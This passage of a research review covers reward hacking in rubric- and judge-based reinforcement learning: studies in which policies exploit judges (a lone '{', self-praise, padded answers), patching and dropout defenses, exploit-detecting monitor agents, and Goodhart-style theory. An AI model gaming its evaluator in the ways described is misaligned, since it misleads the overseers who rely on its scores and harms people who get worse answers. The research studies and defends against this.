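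Lyu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of patch, a rule that rejects one known pattern. They repeated four runs in which a policy had exploited its judge, adding one such rule to each, and all four policies exploited the judge again. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but the policy had been using a different one and kept using it. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over in the original run. A different pattern then took over, 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

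This is what we would expect if policies replace blocked exploits with others, but the 14 planted patterns made replacement easy because a substitute was always available. A policy without planted patterns never learned to use them to exploit one of the same judges. Li and colleagues, who hardened their judge against many strings at once and planted none, saw no collapses in 20 new runs. A patch that covers a whole family of patterns may work even when blocking them one at a time does not.

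General progress in language models can also remove known exploits. Lyu and colleagues tried the 14 patterns on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, but none of the other patterns on more than about 3%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5%. Lyu and colleagues left Qwen3.8-27B out of their training experiments because it offered the policy too little to exploit, so they didn't test whether a policy trained against it would find new exploits.

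A judge can also change during training. Wang and colleagues review some methods that collect new labels for the policy's latest outputs, and others that alternate between training the policy to raise its score and training the reward model to resist those attempts. They warn that such updates may not be enough, since the policy and the judge could settle into a subtler form of exploitation that neither corrects.

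Gao and colleagues calculated how much updating the reward model might help. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model before each part. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the parts add up to d, the final true reward increases by βd log k. With the earlier values α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy that travels a distance of 7.4 against one reward model ends with a true reward of zero. With two reward models, each used for half the distance, it ends at about 2.6, above the peak of 1.36 for a single reward model.

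Keeping β constant means assuming that each new reward model is as easy to exploit as the last. Even then, updating helps, because each reward model is replaced before the policy has exploited it much. Continual new exploits would therefore not rule out long training if developers can replace the judge often enough. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very large k, and they had not tested it.

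The calculation also assumes that every new judge learns from correct labels. An answer key can supply these for arithmetic, but labels for essays and advice have to come from people or another model. If Liu and colleagues had retrained the smaller judge on gpt-oss-120b's labels for their best policy's refusals, the judge would have learned to give those refusals high scores.

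## Errors of the judge and gaps in what it is told to check

A policy can earn a high score for a bad answer because the judge makes a mistake or because the rubric leaves something out. Suppose a rubric for a question about diabetes gives credit for naming three symptoms. If the judge gives that credit to an answer that names only two, it has made an error, and stronger judges and correct labels can reduce such errors. But suppose another answer names all three symptoms and then recommends a dangerous dose of insulin. If the rubric has no criterion about doses, the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the answer full marks.

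Only the first case is a defect in the judge. A more accurate judge would withhold the credit in that case, but it would still score the dangerous answer just as highly. People who debate whether developers can patch judges often count both cases as judge failures, which makes it hard to tell what a better judge would fix.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each criterion k, the judge outputs gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The weight wₖ is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is:

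R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive criteria) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative criteria)] / Σ |wₖ| (all criteria)

For example, under a rubric with weights 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault in the third scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the whole panel rejects 39 of 100 equally weighted, newly credited criteria, the rate is 39%.

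| Judge and field | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

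The high starting rates, including the 39%, apply only to newly credited criteria, not to all credit. These criteria are probably borderline more often than others, and judges err most on borderline cases. The rate can also rise just because real improvement slows, which makes false credit a larger share of new credit. But the policy did get worse by other measures. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

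Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, such as naming two of three symptoms. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as an unstated reason. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

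The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly identical and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics. The results fit at least as well with the view that the errors can be patched, since the strong judge made far fewer errors of every type. The three types are also so broad that most mistakes in checking a list would fall into one of them.

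The sevenfold difference is larger than the judges' error rates on ordinary answers would lead one to expect. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong judge and three to four times as many science criteria. The counts suggest that training widened the difference between the two judges, although they are not strictly comparable because the earlier test used the panel's majority and the later one required unanimity.

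All of this assumes that the panel is right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80 in both fields, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the panel is no better than the strong judge, so either could be wrong when they disagree, and some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's errors. The answers the experts graded came from older models that had not trained against any of these judges.

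### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a judge's errors harder to exploit without changing the judge. At every training step, they remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a "well-organized" criterion, the summary adds nothing to its reward on the steps when that criterion is missing.

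They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate questions, using HealthBench-Hard for medicine and a benchmark called ResearchQA for science. Its scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy were:

| Field and dropout | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
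| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the policy's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. In medicine, stopping at the peak would have worked about as well without dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge. Removing about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

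The method's mathematics may explain why it slows exploitation without ending it. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, randomly dropping criteria multiplies every answer's average advantage by the same factor. An exploit that raises an answer's advantage under the full rubric therefore still raises it on average. Dropping criteria also makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows learning of the exploit.

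The medical results are also less certain than the science ones. The largest gain from dropout in medicine was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter policy. When Yang and colleagues repeated that setting, the average was 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. In science, scores were higher with dropout in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.0 points, though each comparison came from a single run.

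Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. This raised the average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but in the one setting they ran twice, grouping lowered the average in the earlier pair of runs.

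### Detecting exploitation from training outputs

Developers could also watch for exploitation and stop the run. To test whether this works, they need to know when an exploit began, which is hard to establish with a natural flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this with a testbed called CHERRL, in which researchers plant the flaw themselves. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second checks for a planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds one. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can see each score separately.

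They planted preferences for particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and a medical one. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of preference and task, after 68 to 478 steps. It generally found a preference sooner when early answers with the preferred feature also tended to be good. The two it never exploited, friendly closings in instruction following and a fixed format in medical answers, were probably too rare for it to find. Exploitation did not always leave the model worse than before training. Without a planted flaw, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score still rose to 44.4 with the preference for particular words, but fell to 36.1 with the one for self-praise.

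The researchers then gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each run, but not the two judges' separate scores. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a guess about what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. It found the exploit in all six runs. In five it placed the start within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth, where the fixed format spread gradually, it was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the exploit in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

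This is promising for flaws that leave a repeated pattern in the answers. But each run had only one planted flaw, and all six runs contained an exploit, so the test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also detects exploits without fixing them.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as a policy learns to cover the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept narrowing to the end of training, so it gave no warning.

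### Accurate verdicts on worse answers

Yet the policy from that run wrote worse answers by another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and repeated this on HealthBench prompts:

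| Quality | Training rubrics' prompts, before → after | HealthBench prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench, where a majority of the panel preferred the original model on about 57% of the prompts that produced a clear verdict.

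The overall rating still fell with the stronger training judge, but by less. In medicine, it fell by about one point, compared with 2.26 with the weak judge. In science, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. So judge error accounted for only part of the decline in these runs.

The judging without a rubric was not fully neutral, because its prompt names the first five qualities in the table and asks for a count of false claims. One or two false claims earn a 5 for correctness, and five or more earn a 1. The prompt also tells the judge to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's, so they would lose points for correctness even if the same share of their claims were false. That may be roughly what happened. As answers to the same prompt included more of what the rubric asked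 for, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims did not.

A patient might well prefer the shorter answer. But the experts checked the panel only on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall, and each of the four runs used a single random seed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with a different policy, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each question. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both sets, so a difference between graders can't explain the gap. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

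The reversal does not occur in every task. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine. They both preferred the trained model almost every time in writing and more often than not in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%.

### Whether the rubric causes the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that their rubrics reward adding material and barely penalize bad material. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is correlational because they did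 not retrain with different rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead points to the adding up of criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained policies on criteria with the same wording, but grouped so that a group earned credit only if every criterion in it was met. This recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Scoring the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, while shortening answers by 42% recovered almost nothing.

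How the criteria are combined matters, as does what they leave out. Neither problem is an error in the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. Most of the loss remained after the criteria were grouped, so missing criteria could explain some of it.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the missing penalty directly, using the same base policy and source of medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. They kept the usual measure of how much of the rubric an answer covers, called recall (Rec), and added precision (Prec), the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines them:

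F = (1 + β²) × Prec × Rec / (β² × Prec + Rec)

With β set to 1, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric but has 25% precision scores 0.38, while one with 70% on both scores 0.70. Repetition lowers precision, because sentences that address the same criterion share the credit for it.

The policy trained on coverage alone beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons made without a rubric. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0%, and on HealthBench from 22.1% to 74.1%. The policy covered about as much of the rubric as before, in much shorter answers. This is much stronger evidence about cause than the correlations. However, GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons with the same prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favors concise and correct answers, and the new reward trains for those same qualities. Ryu and colleagues report that the policy was still preferred to the original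 under other judging prompts.

Better judges can therefore solve much of the problem of wrong verdicts on stated criteria, but applying an incomplete rubric more accurately does not supply the missing criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, interprets the results of Mahmoud and colleagues in the same way. Randomly dropping criteria cannot fill the gap either, because it adds none to the rubric. An agent that monitors training might notice answers tripling in length, but it would still have to decide whether the extra material was an improvement.

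A capable judge can help fill the gap if developers ask it about more than the rubric covers. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026), for example, uses judgments of which answer is better overall to recover qualities the rubric misses. But the judge can also make mistakes on these added questions. The precision reward requires it to decide whether every sentence is true and necessary, and Ryu and colleagues found that the judges they considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity. A policy trained on that reward can learn to exploit errors in those verdicts too.

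## The argument that any learned judge fails under enough optimization

Each exploit described so far might be due to one judge, one policy or one rubric. A general argument holds that no learned judge can escape the problem. It has four premises:

1. A judge that learned from finite data makes errors somewhere outside those data.
2. Optimizing for a high score leads a policy to outputs where the judge errs.
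3. On those outputs, the judge's errors outweigh real differences in quality.
4. Patching known errors doesn't exhaust the supply of new ones.

According to this argument, a policy trained hard enough against any learned judge will end up writing bad outputs that get high scores. "Hard enough" could mean unlimited training or the amount that developers actually do. A weaker conclusion is that a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't guarantee that training against it will produce a good result.

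### Errors outside the training data

Two judges can agree on every training example but disagree on other answers, where at least one of them must be wrong. These errors can be larger on rarer answers. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1, with a mean squared error of ε² over the starting policy's answers. If one answer makes up a share p of those answers, the judge's score for it can be off by at most ε/√p.

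If ε is 0.05, a judge that scores everything else perfectly could still give full marks to a worthless answer that appears once in 400 outputs. If ε is 0.01, that answer could appear at most once in 10,000 outputs. Cutting ε to a fifth therefore makes the worst possible exploit 25 times rarer but doesn't rule it out.

If a task had only ten possible answers, all fairly common, enough data would make a learned judge's error small on every one. But an essay has so many possible versions that almost all of them are extremely rare, and we can infer almost nothing about the judge's error on any one version from its average accuracy.

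The first premise is therefore close to certain, but it doesn't establish much. The errors could be small, or they could all be rejections of good answers, which slow learning without rewarding bad answers. They could also occur only on strings that no policy would ever produce.

### Whether optimization reaches the errors

Best-of-n selection can find a rare error even when the judge is accurate on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves this by constructing a bad case for each n. An answer that makes up 3/n of the starting policy's outputs appears in a sample of n about 95% of the time. If the reward model overrates that answer, best-of-n can fall short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 × ε√n, where ε is the reward model's average error. Quadrupling n doubles this lower bound even if ε stays the same.

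A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Share of starting outputs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the starting policy's outputs, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, so the scores look informative. Best-of-n selection gives these results:

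| Samples (n) | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

At first, selection mostly replaces middling answers with good ones. Once the middling answers are gone, it can raise the score further only by replacing good answers with the exploit. Stopping at n = 4 would therefore improve the answers this judge selects, but continuing to n = 100 would leave them well below their starting quality.

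The theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards might seem to rule out such a safe early stage. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates it, the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Even if a policy is kept very close to its starting point, the policies within that range therefore include two that the judge ranks in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score.

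But training doesn't move between arbitrary pairs of policies. At any point, there is a direction of change that raises the judge's score fastest and one that raises true quality fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises the score and lowers quality. Training tends to follow the first direction, though, and a small step along it raises both score and quality if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart.

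*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this geometry to explain why quality often rises before it falls. The possible policies form a region with flat sides, because no action can have a probability below zero. Training first moves through the interior, where score and quality can rise together. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower quality. Similarly, the turn in the three-answer example comes when the policy no longer gives middling answers.

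They also measured how often quality falls by training policies in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, on mixtures of the true reward and a random one. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, so a decline is common but not inevitable. The figure includes any decline, however small, and doesn't transfer to language-model judges, whose errors are not random mixtures.

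Practical limits on optimization also weaken the second premise. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as frequent as it was, so an exploit that starts at one in a trillion remains very unlikely to appear for any practical n. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, but it can reinforce only what the policy already produces. The bad case in the best-of-n proof is exactly frequent enough for n samples to find it, and the proof doesn't show how often that is true of a real judge's worst errors.

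### Whether the errors outweigh quality

The third premise depends partly on how large the judge's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors become at least exponentially rarer as they grow, while heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² in one case and e⁻ᵗ in the other. A policy can raise its average score by writing answers with errors above t more often, while leaving its other answers alone:

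| Kind of error | t | Share of answers above t, before → after | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 1 in a million → 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion → 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ → 1% | 10 | 9.9 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can get the same rise in score at an ever smaller KL divergence by using rarer, more extreme errors, so a KL penalty can't prevent this. In the second row, the policy writes the same kinds of answers as before 99.999% of the time, so its real quality barely changes. With light-tailed errors, the extreme answers start out so rare that making them common requires a large divergence.

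Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true quality than it has. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy merely fails to improve. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

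The kind of optimization matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the score grows no faster than a power of log n. The outcome also depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to quality's.

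#### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

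The experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly, because ordinary sampling can't reveal an error that occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is far from catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are small and old by current standards.

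The favorable theorem requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a judge that errs only on mediocre answers. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers with errors in their favor, so strong selection returns average quality to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues think a similar dependence probably explains why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

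The third premise can also hold when every distribution is normal. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), right answers have an average score of μ_c and wrong answers have a lower average of μ_w, but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). Taking more samples first helps and then hurts. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly:

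n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and σ_c is 1. The turning point is at about 7 samples if σ_w is 1.5, about 3,000 if it is 1.25, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. All three judges fail eventually, but a developer who takes 1,000 samples would have trouble with only the first.

#### Judges with bounded scores

Many language-model judges give scores between 0 and 1, so their errors can't exceed 1 and catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense can't occur. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it, but they warn that an artificial bound can cause unintended behavior when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) has to redefine a heavy tail to mean that many answers score close to 1, and a light tail to mean that very few do.

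A bound on the score doesn't prevent exploitation, however. An answer of "{" that scores 1 can still come to dominate the policy's answers if honest attempts usually score 0. For these judges, the third premise depends on whether the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's honest attempts.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches an optimistic conclusion using a simplified model of GRPO. It assumes that every answer is either good or bad and that the judge accepts each kind at a fixed rate. If the judge accepts good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, bad answers die out, and the size of the gap affects only how quickly this happens.

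*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on policies whose programming answers were checked by test suites that missed some bugs. The study fixed its hypotheses and margins in advance and covered three model families. Wrongly accepted answers became rarer in one family and no more common in the other two. But close to half of the reward given in error went to answers with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, which can't be seen from the averages.

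Wang's arithmetic experiments show how the prediction can fail. Before training, the judges accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones, yet the policies still learned to write wrong answers that passed. These judges gave graded rewards, so the model doesn't apply exactly. But the main difference is probably that the false-positive rate doesn't stay fixed, because a policy can stop writing the wrong answers that the judge rejects and write more of those it accepts.

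The third premise is therefore true of some judges and false of others, and it is most likely to hold on hard prompts.

### Whether patches run out

The fourth premise concerns patching most directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy gives three conditions under which a system keeps replacing each blocked option with a similar one. The system must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion. The options must be too numerous and complicated for anyone to describe all those similar to a blocked one. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they want.

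Chess doesn't meet the third condition. The game is too complicated for anyone to list its good moves, but a program can identify checkmate exactly, so its developers don't have to keep patching it against bad play.

Yudkowsky argues that a short instruction such as "don't do anything of low value" can't replace the patches, because the phrase stands for something very complicated. He compares it to the word "poisonous", which is easy to say although the set of poisonous molecules has no simple chemical description. He also doubts that a set of labelled examples would cover every case.

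A commenter on the entry replied that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes one thing minus a list of exceptions. Retraining a judge differs from adding exceptions to it because a learned judge can generalize from examples, unlike a list of banned strings. When Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on opening sentences that contained no answer, it also became better at rejecting punctuation marks. The dispute is over how far a judge generalizes, and the experiments so far are mixed. Lyu and colleagues' policies replaced blocked patterns with others, while Li and colleagues' hardened judge withstood 20 runs.

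Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the system's options continuing to widen, so that the problem returns after designers patch the system. If a policy's abilities stayed fixed, patches could eventually cover the exploits it can find, even if many others existed.

#### Compression

Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect new exploits. People value many qualities in an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but a judge reduces them to a simple score. Different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then get the same score, and optimization pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. Updating the judge during optimization may only preserve blind spots that it shares with the policy. Wang and colleagues conclude that ad hoc patches aren't enough.

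The hypothesis describes many known exploits well, but compression alone can't be the cause. In the paper's notation, the true objective also assigns each answer a single number. A judge that output exactly that number would compress just as much and leave nothing to exploit. Exploits arise when a judge gives the same score to answers of different value, and how often a judge does this is an empirical question.

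Wang and Huang's proof that agents neglect unmeasured qualities has a similar gap. It assumes that evaluation completely misses some qualities and that the agent responds to the evaluation to a degree λ, between 0 and 1. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each yields the square root of the effort spent on it, and evaluation covers only one. Total quality is highest when effort is split equally. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 20% of its effort on the uncovered quality, and total quality is 5% below its maximum. With λ at 0.9, those figures are 1% and 23%.

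These are shortfalls from an ideal, so training may still have improved the agent. The proof doesn't show that every evaluation misses some qualities in practice, or that the loss is serious.

Wang and Huang also argue that the supply of exploits grows as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and each pair of tools may add another, so ten tools could need 55 checks and 100 tools could need 5,050. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities they cover falls towards zero. This assumes that checking each quality takes some minimum amount of resources. A judge that reads an agent's whole record might assess thousands of interactions without separate work on each, though it would surely assess some badly.

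Developers may not need to remove every error from a judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under the assumptions of its repair method, that the best policy for a repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy, as measured by the true reward. The repaired reward can still rank many other pairs of policies wrongly. Doing at least as well as the reference policy is a much easier standard to meet than removing every error, and it is the relevant one for many purposes.

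### Guarantees for limited optimization

The four premises don't determine how far a policy can safely be optimized. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric analysis. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the judge's reward and the true one, where an angle of 0 means they rank all policies identically. It stops training when the gain in score per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the largest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the largest rate.

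The rule prevented a decline in every experiment. But because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might begin to fall, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer who underestimates θ also loses the protection against a decline. Estimating θ for a language-model judge runs into the original problem, because it requires knowing how the judge errs on answers that the policy doesn't yet write.

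Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, need only the correlation r between score and true quality on the starting policy's own outputs. Developers can estimate this by having people rate a sample. Let G be how far training has raised the average score, in standard deviations of the starting scores. Let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. For a policy that writes only one answer, which originally made up a share p of outputs, D is √(1/p − 1). Then:

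Improvement in true quality ≥ (1/r) × [G − √(1 − r²) × D]

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's true quality. It is certain to be positive if G/D exceeds √(1 − r²), which is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. This test is close to that of Karwowski and colleagues, in that the score has to rise fast enough for the distance traveled.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.88, so G/D has to exceed 0.48. A policy that always gives the good answer has a G of 0.97 and a D of 1.02. The formula guarantees an improvement of at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.00. A policy that always gives the exploit has a higher G, at 1.25, but a D of 7. The formula allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.2.

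Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favors answers the starting policy rarely gave. They tested it on a language-model task where a large reward model stood in for true quality. The starting policy scored 16.4. Training lowered the score to 9.2 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Training without a penalty also ended below the starting policy in the four other tasks, which included traffic control and insulin dosing.

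The guarantee has two weaknesses for a developer who wants large improvements. First, D depends only on how rare an answer was, so it is the same for a brilliant new answer and an equally rare exploit. Second, with r at 0.88, a policy that always gave an answer that used to appear once in 1,000 outputs would need a score gain of about 15 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee an improvement.

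The guarantee is also sensitive to small errors in r. Suppose a yes-or-no judge errs only on an exploit that makes up 1 in 1,000 answers, and half of all answers are good. The true r is 0.998, and with that value the formula correctly gives no assurance about a policy that writes only the exploit. But a sample of 500 answers would probably contain no exploit. In that case, the developer would estimate r at exactly 1, the recommended penalty would be zero, and training could produce a policy that writes only the exploit.

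### Which conclusion survives

A learned judge would very likely fail under unlimited optimization, but this is not proved. With unlimited training and no penalty, a policy ends up giving only the answer that the judge scores highest for each prompt, and the judge fails if that answer is bad. It is hard to believe that the highest-scoring of 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings would usually be a good answer, since the judge's training data contained nothing like most of them. But premises 1 and 2 don't imply that it is bad, and a judge that scores many other answers wrongly could still give a good answer the highest score. Developers also don't train without limit in practice.

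Whether a judge fails under an attainable amount of optimization depends on how common the exploits are, how the judge scores them compared with honest work, and how far training goes. The general argument alone doesn't settle this. In the normal-distribution example, a modest change in the spread of scores moves the turning point from 7 samples to 270,000. Researchers can use theory to identify what to measure, but they need the measurements to tell whether a particular judge will last through a particular training run.

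High average accuracy still doesn't guarantee that a judge will hold up under optimization. Any imperfect judge, however accurate on average, can still have an exploit that is rare at first but later dominates the policy's outputs. Developers can recover a guarantee by limiting how far the policy moves, if they know how well the judge's scores track true quality on the starting policy's outputs. But that guarantee covers only modest changes, and developers use reinforcement learning largely to get answers that the starting policy would rarely have written.

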